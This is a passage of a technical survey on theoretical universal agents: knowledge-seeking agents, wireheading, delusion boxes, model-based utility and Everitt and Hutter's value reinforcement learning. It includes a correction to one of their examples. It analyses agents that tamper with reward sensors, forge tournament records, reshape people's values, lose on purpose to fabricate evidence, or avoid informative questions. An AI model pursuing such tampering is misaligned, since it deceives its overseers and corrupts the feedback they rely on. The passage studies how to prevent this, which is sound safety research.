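Σ(ν) w(ν) · KL(ν ‖ ξ)

If all the candidates make the same predictions about the screen, the mixture makes them too, so every term is 0 no matter how random the patterns are.

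A single percept can make this agent less certain and so give it negative utility. If evidence moves it from 99 per cent confidence in one of two candidates to 50 per cent, its entropy rises from 0.08 bits to 1 bit. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) instead measures information gain as the divergence of the agent's beliefs after the percept from its beliefs before it, so the same evidence counts as a gain of about 2.3 bits. The two measures have the same expected value, so an agent that plans perfectly would make the same choices with either.

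The Kullback-Leibler agent's total utility is also limited, because its undiscounted utilities add up to its initial entropy minus its final entropy. An agent that begins with 50 equally likely candidates can collect at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, over its lifetime, while the Shannon agent can collect 10 bits from the screen at every step.

*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced this agent and proved that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take, a guarantee AIXI lacks. The agent also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. This answers a worry Orseau raised with Muehlhauser, that an agent whose only goal is to predict its future might jump into a pit where every observation is the same and predict perfectly from then on. The Kullback-Leibler agent would gain nothing from the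 pit, because it would still not know what the rest of the world was like.

Besides noise, another difficulty is that AIXI's probabilities may add up to less than 1. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives an example with deterministic environments that an agent can tell apart only by taking one particular action. It shows that knowledge-seeking agents may fail to seek knowledge there unless the probabilities are rescaled.

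### Hooked on noise

One of the AIXIjs browser demonstrations puts a noise tile next to the agent's starting square. The tile gives no reward and produces random percepts from a set so large that each is less probable than anything else the agent expects to find. Aslanides reports that the Square and Shannon agents stop exploring and watch the tile for the rest of the run. The Kullback-Leibler agent ignores it and explores the grid normally.

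Aslanides designed the tile as a trap, but much weaker noise would also trap the Shannon agent. If the usual dispenser could be on any of 50 squares, stepping onto a new square gives a payout with probability 0.015, which is worth 0.11 bits to the agent. After the agent finds the dispenser, the uncertain payouts are worth only 0.81 bits per step. A tile that tossed a fair coin would be worth 1 bit per step, so the agent would prefer it to everything else in the grid. The Kullback-Leibler agent would value the new square at about 0.1 bits and the coin toss at 0.

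The Kullback-Leibler agent can ignore the tile because its candidate worlds all make the same predictions about it. If the agent had to discover that the tile was random, it would probably watch the tile for a while first, but it would learn less and less from it.

### Exploration scores

Aslanides also compared the three agents on an ordinary grid where the dispenser was the only source of noise. He ran each agent 50 times and recorded the share of reachable squares it had visited after 200 steps. In the usual single-dispenser model, only the dispenser's position is unknown. The more flexible tile-by-tile model, which Aslanides calls the Dirichlet model, gives the agent separate beliefs about each square. The table shows averages ± one standard deviation.

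| Agent | Tile-by-tile model (per cent) | Single-dispenser model (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | 98.8 ± 0.93 | 77.2 ± 20.6 |
| Square | 86.9 ± 7.8 | 66.2 ± 27.4 |
| Shannon | 72.7 ± 10.0 | 65.9 ± 29.6 |

In the tile-by-tile results, the Kullback-Leibler agent leads the Square agent by 12 points, which is about 11 standard errors with 50 runs. Finding the dispenser gives the Kullback-Leibler agent no information about the other squares, so it keeps exploring and has usually seen more than 90 per cent of the grid after 100 steps.

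Its lead of 11 points in the single-dispenser model is only a little over two standard errors, and it has less to do with curiosity. Once a payout has revealed the dispenser, the agent has nothing left to learn. It then wanders at random and crosses some new squares, while the Square and Shannon agents stay on the dispenser because its payouts are unpredictable. An agent that finds the dispenser early can learn everything and still score low, because the score counts only squares visited.

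The gap between the Square and Shannon agents in the tile-by-tile model comes partly from the planner. The planner needs an upper limit on utility, but the Shannon agent's utility has none, because −log₂ ξ(e) grows without bound as a percept becomes less probable. Aslanides had to choose a limit arbitrarily. If the limit is too low, the agent pursues very unlikely outcomes. For example, after 30 visits to an empty square, the model still gives a chance of up to 1 in 32 that the square holds a dispenser, and finding one would be worth at least 5 bits. If the limit is too high, the search spreads its samples too thinly. The Square agent avoids this problem because its utility always lies between −1 and 0.

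Aslanides's reward measurements suggest caution about all these comparisons. In the single-dispenser grid, the only source of noise is also the only source of reward, so an agent that stays to observe the noise also receives reward. The Square and Shannon agents received more reward than the reward learner, although all three had the same beliefs, discount factor, planning horizon and number of samples. Aslanides had expected the reward learner to do at least as well as any other agent with the same beliefs.

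He considered two explanations and doubted both. Noise might be easier for the planner to find than reward, but giving the reward learner 2,000 samples per decision instead of 600 made little difference. A bug might affect only reward learners, but the agents' code differs only in the line that defines their utility. The result is possible in theory, since a reward learner that looks only six steps ahead in a 200-step run isn't guaranteed to earn the most reward. But that doesn't explain why the agents that watched noise did better, since they looked no further ahead. The noise demonstration is more trustworthy than the scores because simple arithmetic predicts the same behaviour.

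### Is watching noise a kind of wireheading?

Orseau told Muehlhauser that one could well consider an agent's addiction to a detuned television "self-delusion". It is not wireheading in the strict sense, because the agent leaves its sensors alone and the television does show the patterns it sees. The mistake is in the utility function, which rewards surprise as a substitute for learning. This makes the agent more like Ring and Orseau's circling robot.

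In a deterministic world, an agent that observes apparent noise may be learning true facts about its world, though these facts are of no use to anyone. A program that produces the noise must determine every pattern in advance, so each pattern the agent sees eliminates the programs that predicted a different one.

An agent that used a delusion box to produce the noise would be wireheading. Ring and Orseau's box can't produce noise, because it only runs the program the agent sends. But if the box also contained a random number generator, a Square or Shannon agent could replace its view of the chessboard with random patterns and count each one as a discovery. The Kullback-Leibler agent would have no reason to do so.

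The Kullback-Leibler agent might instead tamper with its own beliefs, like the cleaning robot that edits its memory. If it measured its progress by reading its beliefs from memory, it could reduce their entropy to 0 by overwriting them with false certainty. Orseau told Muehlhauser that he and Ring had studied environments that can rewrite an agent's memory of its history, and that the agent generally has difficulty noticing. His claim that knowledge "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment" therefore holds only if the agent's memory is not part of the environment.

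### What a pure knowledge seeker is good for

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because the real world offers many ways to deceive oneself and this agent is the least prone to self-deception. Orseau adds that, unlike AIXI, it needs no teacher to define its tasks and is therefore fully autonomous. It also doesn't have to choose, as a reward learner does, between using what it knows and looking for something better, because exploring is its whole task.

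The agent's autonomy is also the main objection to it. A designer could get it to play good chess only by making good chess informative. It would have no incentive to keep playing an opponent whose replies it could predict, and it might lose games on purpose to see what the judge would do. Its utility function also gives it no reason to avoid damaging what it studies, unless the damage would prevent it from learning more. When Ring and Orseau say that the agent behaves as designed, they mean that it investigates the inner environment, which does not establish that anyone would want it to.

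Knowledge-seeking has a more practical use as part of a reward learner. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp normally acts to maximise reward but also calculates how much it expects to learn by exploring. If that amount exceeds a threshold, it follows the Kullback-Leibler agent's policy for a while. Aslanides and colleagues note that BayesExp achieves a form of the long-run optimality that AIXI lacks, but needs a schedule of thresholds. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* describes Inq, a reward learner that considers exploratory expeditions of many lengths and sets out on each with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain.

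Neither design inherits the knowledge seeker's indifference to the delusion box, because both agents still want reward.

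## Agents whose utility depends on the world instead of their inputs

A knowledge-seeking agent gains little from a delusion box, but designers can't set it a task. Hibbard wanted an agent that designers could give almost any goal and that would still not delude itself. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, he proposes computing the agent's utility from its model of the world. The agent builds this model entirely from its inputs, but the inputs count only as evidence about the world. For example, if the agent puts a picture of checkmate in front of its own camera, the picture is not evidence that it has won.

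Hibbard based the idea on his own motives. He can't see his dogs, but he is confident they are in the kitchen, and because he can't hear them, he believes they are resting. He judges their happiness from this mental picture, not from what he can see. When he watches a film, the images change his model of a make-believe world but don't change his beliefs about the dogs.

### Hibbard's two steps

The first step is to find the program q that best explains the history h of actions and observations:

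λ(h) = argmax(q) P(h | q) · ρ(q)

P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce those observations in response to those actions, and ρ(q) is the prior, 2^(−|q|) for a program of |q| bits. These programs can include chance events, and the agent keeps only the best one instead of a mixture. Suppose it has observed 1, 0, 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 gives this sequence a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, while a fair-coin program gives it 0.125. If the coin program is one bit shorter, the agent prefers it. After 100 observations of which 80 are 1, the agent prefers the first program even if it is 27 bits longer.

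The second step is to score what the program describes. The program has internal variables, such as the position on the chessboard, and z is one possible history of their values. The designer's function u_q(h, z) gives each such history a utility, and the agent takes the average:

u(h) = Σ(z) P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

If a won board has utility 1 and any other board has utility 0, then u(h) is the probability that the agent has won, given its history h of actions and observations. If the agent set its delusion box to show checkmate, that action is in h, so seeing checkmate does not raise the probability that it has won.

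In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, a 2012 follow-up, Hibbard adds that Ring and Orseau's self-deluding agents cannot take into account that they have blinded themselves, because their utility ignores their actions. He also specifies that his agent scores its plans with the model it has learned from its past. If it scored each plan with the model it would have afterwards, it might look for evidence for a model that gives higher scores.

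### A worked example

In one of Hibbard's examples, the world contains a variable s that is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps and is then set to true or false at random. The agent sees s through an observation o, and at each step it guesses the next value of s. A correct guess has a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0. The agent can also turn on a simple delusion box, which makes o show whatever value the agent chooses.

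The agent first has to learn that s and o are different. During a training period, a separate utility function motivates it to explore. The agent turns the box on for a step or two, changes o, and turns the box off again. Each time, o returns to its earlier value, so something other than o must have stored that value.

Hibbard specified s in the agent's utility function by a description, "the environment variable that is observed", because the agent had not yet built the model that would give s a name. The agent matches the description to s once it has a model.

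With the box off, the agent guesses correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so its average utility is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the box always on, it never sees s and averages 0.5. It therefore does not keep the box on.

The agent might lose nothing by using the box some of the time, though. If it knew when s was due to change, it could look once at each new value and leave the box on for the other three steps. In Hibbard's other example, the world has a 1 per cent chance of being randomly disturbed at every step, so a single step of false input lowers the expected utility of the next guess from 1 to 0.99. In a fully deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model needs no further observations, and Hibbard accepts that it would place no higher value on continuing to observe. It would still gain nothing from a false input, so it would be indifferent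 to the box.

The result also depends on the agent matching the description to the right variable. If it matched the description to o instead of s, it could guess "true", set the box to show "true", and be right at every step. Its utility would be 1 instead of 0.875, and it would use the box permanently.

Hibbard acknowledged in 2013 that his approach needs an accurate model, but argued that an agent with an inaccurate one would have much simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. But the two problems can overlap, because an agent whose model left out the delusion box would mistake a false checkmate for a real one.

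### Dewey's three kinds of agent

At the same 2011 conference where Ring and Orseau presented the delusion box, Daniel Dewey proposed another alternative to reward. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, distinguishes three kinds of agent by the value they give to a complete history h:

| Agent | Value of history h | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | r₁ + … + rₘ | A source of rewards |
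| Observation-utility maximiser | U(h) | The utility function U |
| Value learner | Σ(U) P(U \| h) · U(h) | A rule for what counts as evidence about U |

Heinisch, in *universal agents and utility functions*, worked out a version of AIXI that is an observation-utility maximiser. To show what is wrong with reward, she describes an agent that is rewarded whenever a man called Bob pushes a button. The agent may threaten Bob, deceive him or have someone else replace him. A utility function over histories could refer to what Bob actually wants, but Heinisch calls writing one a strictly harder problem, because the designer has to know the function in advance. She also calls the approach strictly safer, which is too strong because, as she notes, a designer can set U(h) to the sum of the rewards in h, which makes the agent AIXI again. A commenter on her post added that a machine can use only sensory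 data to tell real utility from apparent utility.

The value learner does not know its utility function, so it weights each candidate U by P(U | h), the probability that U would have if the history h came about. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post about Dewey's design, describes a drone that has to bring its owner a sandwich at home or at work. Suppose the drone is 90 per cent sure that the owner is at work, where deliveries succeed 60 per cent of the time, while deliveries to the home always succeed. Flying to work then has an expected utility of 0.54, and flying home has 0.1. But if the drone's rule for P(U | h) accepts any message reading "I am at home" as proof, the drone can send itself that message, fly home and expect a utility of 1. A better rule would give no weight to messages the drone wrote itself. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, sets out conditions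 under which such agents have a motive to steer what they learn.

### Utility functions for AIXI

A utility function over histories "still only takes what the agent can see", as Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, objects. Mennen's alternative starts from the fact that the program the world runs on and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens. The utility function should therefore take those two things as its input. The value of a sequence of actions a₁ to aₘ that leads to a given history is:

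Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)) · U(q, a₁…aₘ)

The sum is over the programs q that fit the history. U can assign a value based on everything that happens when q is run, including things the agent never sees.

Mennen concludes that this agent is in no danger of wireheading, but the formula does not guarantee this, because it includes AIXI as a special case. Mennen derives the formula by moving AIXI's total reward inside the sum over programs and then replacing the reward with U. If U runs q and adds up the rewards that q outputs, the agent is AIXI.

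The two kinds of utility function also differ less than they seem to. For an agent with a finite life, averaging U(q, a₁…aₘ) over the programs that fit a history, weighted by their probabilities, gives a function of the history alone that leads to the same choices. Hibbard's u(h) is also a function of the history. An agent resists the delusion box because its utility function uses inputs as evidence about something else, and a function of either a history or a program can do this.

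In 2025, Wyeth and Hutter gave the most general treatment of such agents, defining a version of AIXI that maximises any continuous utility function over histories. They did so partly because letting users specify the utility function may help with AI alignment. Continuity means that histories which agree for long enough have almost the same utility. Without it, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent earns 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and nothing if it never does. Pressing one step later is always better, so an agent that keeps choosing the better option waits forever and earns nothing.

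Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous. An earlier paper, de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), shows that under certain assumptions, every policy's expected utility is undefined if the utility function is unbounded. Neither result shows that the agent's behavior would be desirable. Agents that wirehead also meet these conditions, because a discounted sum of rewards is continuous and bounded.

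### Why tampering gains nothing

Everitt and Hutter turned Hibbard's argument into a short theorem. They consider an agent that takes one action, after which the world is in a state s = (š, d). The inner state š contains everything except the tampering, including the chessboard. The delusion function d describes the condition of the reward sensor by mapping the inner reward that the judge issues to the observed reward that the agent receives. It is the identity function if the sensor is intact and always returns 1 if the sensor is stuck at 1.

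A utility agent chooses the action a with the highest expected utility, where B(s | a) is its belief that a will lead to state s:

V(a) = Σ(s) B(s | a) · u(s)

Theorem 22 applies if the utility function ignores the delusion function, so that u(š, d) = u(š) for every d. Everitt and Hutter prove it in one line:

V(a) = Σ(š) Σ(d) B(š, d | a) · u(š) = Σ(š) B(š | a) · u(š)

Since u(š) is the same for every d, summing the probabilities over the sensor conditions leaves only B(š | a). Two actions that have the same effect on the board therefore have the same value, whatever they do to the sensor.

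Under the theorem, the agent gains nothing by tampering, but it may not lose anything either. By Hibbard's argument, an agent with many moves left can lose by tampering with its camera, because it needs the camera to choose those moves well. It therefore has a reason to protect the camera, but not the reward sensor, since a chess player that has a fixed utility function and can see the board doesn't need to know its reward.

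Theorem 25 covers utility functions that depend slightly on the sensor. Suppose that changing d never moves the utility of a state by more than ε from its value with an intact sensor. V(a) is an average of these utilities, so it is also within ε of what it would be if the agent scored every state as though the sensor were intact. An agent choosing between an honest plan and a tampering plan would therefore give up less than ε of real utility to tamper. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and ε is 0.05, the agent would accept a fall of less than 2.5 percentage points in its chance of winning.

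This bound applies to a single state, and small bonuses add up over time. If a stuck sensor gave the chess player an extra 0.05 at every step, the player would gain more from tampering than the 0.02 per step it averages by winning every game.

Everitt and Hutter suggest one way to build utility functions that depend very little on the sensor. The agent represents the world as a long string of bits, scores every short stretch of the string by the same rule, and adds up the scores. If each stretch scores between 0 and 1, and the sensor affects 100 stretches out of a million, tampering with it can change the total by at most 100. They assume that the representation is laid out roughly like the real world and that the designer cares about equally for all parts of the world. This approach might suit a goal such as making people happy wherever they live, but it would not suit chess, because the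 board might take up no more of the string than the sensor does.

### A utility on the world that rewards tampering

Theorem 22 needs its condition. Everitt and Hutter give a counterexample in which the agent's utility is:

u(s) = d(u′(s))

Here u′(s) is the inner reward, and the agent's utility is the value the sensor would output for it. This utility is a function of the state of the world, as Hibbard's approach seems to require, because the sensor is part of the world. It is highest in states where the sensor is stuck at 1.

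Suppose that when a chess player tries, it wins 60 per cent of its games and loses the rest, and when it plays carelessly, it loses every game. The table compares a utility function that scores only the board with the one in the counterexample.

| Plan | Utility scores only the board | Utility reads the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Play to win and leave the sensor alone | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Play to win and fix the sensor at 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
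| Fix the sensor at 1 and play carelessly | −1 | 1 |

The figures in the last column are also the rewards that a reinforcement learner would expect. To avoid wireheading, a designer must therefore define a utility function that depends on the world but ignores the parts of it that carry the evidence.

An agent whose utility depends on the world may still have reason to tamper with parts of it other than its sensors. Suppose a designer gives a game-playing agent a utility of 1 whenever the tournament records show that it won. The records are part of the world's inner state, so the function satisfies the condition of Theorem 22. The agent has no reason to tamper with its reward sensor, but it can get a utility of 1 by forging the records.

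People's opinions can play the same role as the records. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard considers an agent that maximises how highly people rate their own lives, as predicted by its model. He points out that the agent would be motivated to make people easier to satisfy by changing what they value. He proposes rating the future by the values people held when the agent learned its model. A life that someone would have rated 0.4 at that time still counts as 0.4 after the agent has persuaded them to rate it 1. He also counts only the people who existed at that time, so the agent gains nothing by creating people who are easily pleased.

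### The experience machine again

Similarly, Everitt and Hutter's claim that a utility agent would refuse Nozick's experience machine holds only for an agent whose goals lie outside the machine. Pleasant experiences are also facts about the world, since they take place in somebody's brain. An agent whose utility function measured its own pleasure would therefore enter, just as the agent in the counterexample would fix its sensor.

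An agent that refuses the machine would also not necessarily refuse a delusion box. A utility agent that plays chess has a strong reason to stay out of the machine, because inside it the agent could no longer move its pieces. The same agent may be indifferent to a box that falsifies only its reward.

### Writing the utility function

Everitt and Hutter say the main drawback of utility agents is that the utility function must be specified by hand. Hibbard divides the problem by how much the designer knows about the environment beforehand. A designer with complete knowledge can program the model and define utility directly in terms of its variables. Hibbard puts chess in this class, which is right for the abstract game but not for a robot with a camera and a human judge. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, a model-based utility function is impossible.

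For the physical world, the designer writes descriptions, which may include text, images or sounds, and the agent matches them to structures in the model it learns. In Hibbard's example, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy, so the agent has to find John Smith in its model and then his health. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. Hibbard assumes that suitable matching algorithms exist and does not discuss how they work. This is a large assumption, because a wrong match can bring back the motive to tamper, as it would if the agent in his example with variables o and s confused the two.

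Matching is even harder if the designers can't read the model. Everitt and Hutter warn that this may happen with neural networks, and that the designers would then struggle to write a function that takes the network's representation of the world as input. Recent theory offers some help. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that anyone who can query a sufficiently capable agent's policy can recover an approximate model of how its environment changes. This model is more accurate if the agent fails less often or can achieve longer sequences of goals. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's related proof that if an agent adapts perfectly to a wide range of changes in its environment, its behaviour reveals the exact causal structure of everything that affects its utility.

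Neither theorem solves the designer's problem of writing a utility function. The first recovers how an action leads from one state to another, but it requires an existing way to describe the states. The second assumes the agent's utility function is already known.

The goal may be as hard to describe as the world. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) consider machines that assign value to states of affairs instead of maximising reward. According to Hibbard, they surveyed the psychological literature and concluded that people cannot accurately write down their own values. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares gives the example of a machine that has to cure cancer by finding a process that removes cancerous cells from a human body without harming the person. The machine could meet that description and still steal the resources it needed.

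Reinforcement learning avoids both difficulties. A judge can reward a chess-playing agent without understanding its model of the world, and someone who cannot define happiness may still be able to tell whether a result has made them happy.

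## Value reinforcement learning and why it should remove the incentive

In 2016, Everitt and Hutter proposed value reinforcement learning (VRL) to combine the convenience of rewards with a utility agent's resistance to tampering. A judge still gives rewards, but the agent treats them as evidence about what the judge wants, and tries to achieve that. This makes it a value learner in Dewey's sense. Everitt and Hutter add a rule that forbids certain actions. Without the rule, the agent would tamper much as an ordinary reward learner does.

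### From the judge's verdict to the agent's beliefs

As in Theorem 22, the agent takes a single action a, which leads to a state s that includes the condition of its reward sensor. The judge has a true utility function u*, which the agent does not know, and issues the inner reward ř = u*(s). The agent receives only the observed reward r = d(ř), where d is the sensor's delusion function, so it has to learn about u* from r. It keeps two sets of beliefs:

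- B covers what will happen. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r in that state. These beliefs take the sensor into account. If the agent knows that its sensor is stuck at 1, then B(r = 1 | s) is 1.
- C covers what the judge wants. C(u) is the prior probability that a candidate u is the true utility function. Each candidate determines the reward that the judge would issue in each state, so C(r | s) is the total weight of the candidates for which u(s) = r. These beliefs ignore the sensor.

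When the agent observes r in state s, it discards every candidate that would have given a different reward and rescales the rest:

C(u | s, r) = C(u) / C(r | s) if u(s) = r, and 0 otherwise

This would be the correct use of Bayes' rule if r were the inner reward. If the sensor has been altered, the update can be badly wrong. For example, a 1 from a stuck sensor carries no information about the judge, yet the agent would discard every candidate under which its position is not a win.

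A better update would discount rewards that the agent had tampered with. But the agent never observes the reward the judge intended, so it can't learn from data how its evidence relates to that reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that the designers have to specify this relationship, and that a rule that assumes the evidence comes from a rational user does not describe tampered evidence. Everitt and Hutter keep the simple update and try to prevent the agent from entering states where the update would fail.

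### An agent that forges its evidence

The value of an action in VRL is:

V(a) = Σ(s, r, u) B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

For every state and reward that might follow, the agent scores the state with the utility functions it would believe in after seeing that reward. Everitt and Hutter call an agent that simply maximises this value U-VRL, for unconstrained VRL. Their Lemma 27 shows that it is equivalent to a reward learner. After the update, only candidates with u(s) = r have any weight, so their average score for the state must be r:

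Σ(u) C(u | s, r) · u(s) = r

Substituting this into the formula for V(a) gives the expected observed reward, which is what a reward learner maximises, so treating reward as evidence does not remove the incentive to tamper.

Everitt and Hutter's Example 18 shows what the agent does instead of playing chess. The possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1. The agent can reach a neutral position or a lost one, and can also give its sensor any delusion function it likes. It considers two candidates:

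| Candidate | Prior probability | Utility of the neutral position | Utility of the lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The true function, u₁, describes a judge who wants the agent to avoid losing, while the other candidate describes one who wants it to lose.

Suppose the agent loses with its sensor stuck at 1. It will certainly observe a reward of 1. The judge would have issued −1 under u₁, so the agent discards u₁ and becomes certain of u₂, which gives the lost position a utility of 1. This plan is therefore worth 1 and the neutral position 0, so the agent loses on purpose, using the stuck sensor to produce false evidence that losing was right.

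The example also shows a gap in Lemma 27. An ordinary reward learner would value fixing its sensor at 1 in the neutral position just as highly. The unconstrained VRL agent cannot evaluate that plan, because neither candidate allows a reward of 1 there and the update would divide by zero. Everitt and Hutter assign the plan a value of 0. The equivalence is therefore exact only for rewards that at least one candidate allows, but that is enough to give the agent an incentive to tamper.

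### The consistency test

An action is consistency-preserving (CP) if, in every state it might lead to, B and C give each reward the same probability:

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every r, whenever B(s | a) > 0

The constrained agent, CP-VRL, chooses the action with the highest V(a) from those that pass this test.

Suppose a chess-playing agent has no idea which positions are wins, so C assigns probability 1/3 to each of the rewards −1, 0 and 1. With an intact sensor, B assigns the same probabilities. With the sensor stuck at 1, B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while C still assigns it 1/3. Because B and C no longer match, the agent is not allowed to fix its sensor at 1.

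Everitt and Hutter assume that B and C agree in every state where the sensor is intact, which designers may find hard to arrange in practice. Under this assumption, any action that is certain to leave the sensor intact passes the test. They also assume that at least one action passes.

The consistency test only requires the designers to query the agent for probabilities. Forbidding any action that alters the sensor would be simpler, but the designers would then have to find the sensor's condition in the agent's representation of the world, which they may be unable to read. However, some altered sensors pass the consistency test. For example, if every candidate counts a position as a win, C assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, and so does B with the sensor stuck at 1. This is harmless for that one reward, because the judge would have issued a 1 anyway.

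### Why forging evidence no longer pays

Lemma 13 states that a CP action cannot change what the agent expects to believe about the judge. Take any state that the action might lead to, and average the agent's later belief in a candidate u over the rewards it might see there:

Σ(r) B(r | s) · C(u | s, r)

The test allows C(r | s) to replace B(r | s). Writing out the update then gives:

Σ(r) C(r | s) · C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s) = C(u) · Σ(r) C(r | s, u) = C(u)

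Here C(r | s, u) is 1 for the reward that u gives in state s and 0 for all others, so its sum over all rewards is 1. The average later belief therefore equals the present belief. Everitt and Hutter call an action with this property "expected ethics preserving".

Theorem 14 follows in one step. In the formula for V(a), the utility u(s) does not depend on r, so the agent can first sum over the rewards. By Lemma 13, that sum is C(u), and what remains is:

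V(a) = Σ(s, u) B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The observed reward has dropped out, so the agent ranks the allowed actions by the states they lead to, using its current beliefs about what the judge wants. It gains nothing by steering its evidence towards an easier goal.

The candidate utility functions must also not depend on the sensor, as in Theorem 22. No update would rule out a candidate that equals the sensor's output, because it always matches the reward the agent observes. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such candidates might start with too little weight to matter.

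### How the agent can still learn

An agent whose expected beliefs never change can still learn from what it observes. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, deciding to look in the fridge should not affect your opinion about whether there is milk in it, but seeing milk should. Tampering would be like deciding to look while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

The same holds for the chess player in Example 18. If it loses with an intact sensor, it expects either to see −1 and become certain of u₁, with probability 2/3, or to see 1 and become certain of u₂, with probability 1/3. Its average later belief in u₂ is still 1/3, but it learns exactly what the judge wants.

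Theorem 14 reduces V(a) to a formula with only present beliefs. An agent built to maximise that formula directly would never learn if C were fixed. If C changed after each reward, the agent's goal would change at every step and, like a realistic agent protecting its goal, it would have a reason to stop learning.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives an example of this problem. An agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It thinks cakes and deaths are equally likely to be the good thing, and it can ask which is right before it acts. The agent evaluates both asking and not asking by its present beliefs, which make one cake worth 0.5 and three deaths worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, for a value of 1.5. If it asks, it will end up with one cake or three deaths, each with probability 1/2, for an average value of only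 1, so it prefers not to ask.

If the agent scores each outcome using the beliefs it will hold at that point, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks. This is why V(a) uses the later beliefs C(u | s, r). But using them also gives the agent a reason to manipulate them, as the unconstrained chess player does. The consistency test is meant to remove that reason.

### Conservation of expected ethics

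Everitt and Hutter adapted their rule from a principle that Armstrong calls conservation of expected ethics. Under this principle, no action should change the expected probability that a given utility function is the correct one. It is based on a rule of probability that the average of the beliefs an agent might hold after seeing a piece of evidence must equal its belief beforehand. If the agent expected the evidence to make it more confident, it should already be more confident.

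Suppose the agent with the cake has worked out that, if it asks, the answer will be "cake". Asking then leads to one cake, worth 1. Not asking leaves it undecided and is still worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. This violates the principle, because asking would predictably raise the probability it assigns to cake from 0.5 to 1. An agent that obeyed the principle would already assign cake a probability of 1.

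In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues trained a simple agent that behaves this way. On a small grid, the agent can collect money, which is worth 10 if banking is its right career, or a stethoscope, which is worth 1 if medicine is. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent can ask its parents which career is right, and both would certainly say medicine. It learns to go straight for the money without asking. The agent's expected reward for this is 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, but by the parents' standard the reward is −0.1.

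Armstrong found that the principle was too weak in some cases. Suppose the agent can make three of one option but only one of the other, and will learn which is easier to make before it acts. Without further advice, it expects a utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A reliable source offers to tell it that the good option is the one that is harder to make. Listening would reduce its expected utility to 1, so it avoids the source. Yet its expected belief that cake is the good option stays at 0.5 whether or not it listens, because cake is as likely to be hard to make as easy to make. Armstrong's stronger principle requires the expected belief to stay the same given any fact, such as that cake is easy to make.

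Everitt and Hutter cite the weaker principle, but Lemma 13 holds separately in every state that an action might lead to, which brings their rule closer to the stronger one. They also use the principle differently from Armstrong, who wanted an agent whose beliefs obeyed the equation whichever action it took, but did not know how to design one. CP-VRL can foresee actions that would shift its beliefs in a chosen direction, but it is not allowed to take them.

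### A mistake in Example 19

Example 19 applies the test to the same chess player, which still gives u₁ a probability of 2/3. Everitt and Hutter state that two ways of altering the sensor are consistency-preserving in both positions. One fixes the reward at 0, and the other reverses its sign. They use Theorem 14 to conclude that losing is worth −1/3 with either alteration, the same as with an intact sensor.

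This is correct for the neutral position, where the judge issues 0 under both candidates and both alterations leave a 0 unchanged. It is wrong for the lost position. With an inverted sensor, the agent expects a reward of 1 whenever u₁ is true, which has probability 2/3. C gives a reward of 1 probability 1/3, because only u₂ would produce it with an unaltered sensor. The definition requires these probabilities to be equal, so inversion fails. Fixing the reward at 0 also fails, because C gives a reward of 0 probability 0 in the lost position.

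| Plan | Chance of seeing a reward of 1 under B | Chance under C | Passes the test | V(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, intact sensor | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Lose, intact sensor | 1/3 | 1/3 | Yes | −1/3 |
| Lose, inverted sensor | 2/3 | 1/3 | No | 1/3 |
| Lose, sensor stuck at 1 | 1 | 1/3 | No | 1 |
| Lose, sensor stuck at 0 | 0 | 1/3 | No | Undefined |

The full VRL formula gives the value of losing with an inverted sensor. With probability 2/3, the agent sees a 1, becomes certain of u₂ and scores the loss at 1. With probability 1/3, it sees −1, becomes certain of u₁ and scores the loss at −1. The total is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, not −1/3. If the test allowed inversion here, the agent would prefer it to the neutral position and lose on purpose.

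Theorem 14 is unaffected because its proof covers only actions for which B and C match, and the mistake was to count inversion as one of them. The example's main conclusion also still holds, because the best allowed action is still to reach the neutral position, with a value of 0. In Everitt and Hutter's own simulation, inversion usually failed the test because the candidates' prior weights were unequal, which is consistent with the correction.

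### Deluded without wanting to be

With equal priors, inversion does pass the test. If u₁ and u₂ each have probability 1/2, the agent expects to see a reward of 1 in the lost position with probability 1/2, whether the sensor is intact or inverted, and this matches the probability under C. By Theorem 14, losing is then worth 0 with either sensor, as is the neutral position, so the agent is indifferent between inverting its sensor and leaving it intact.

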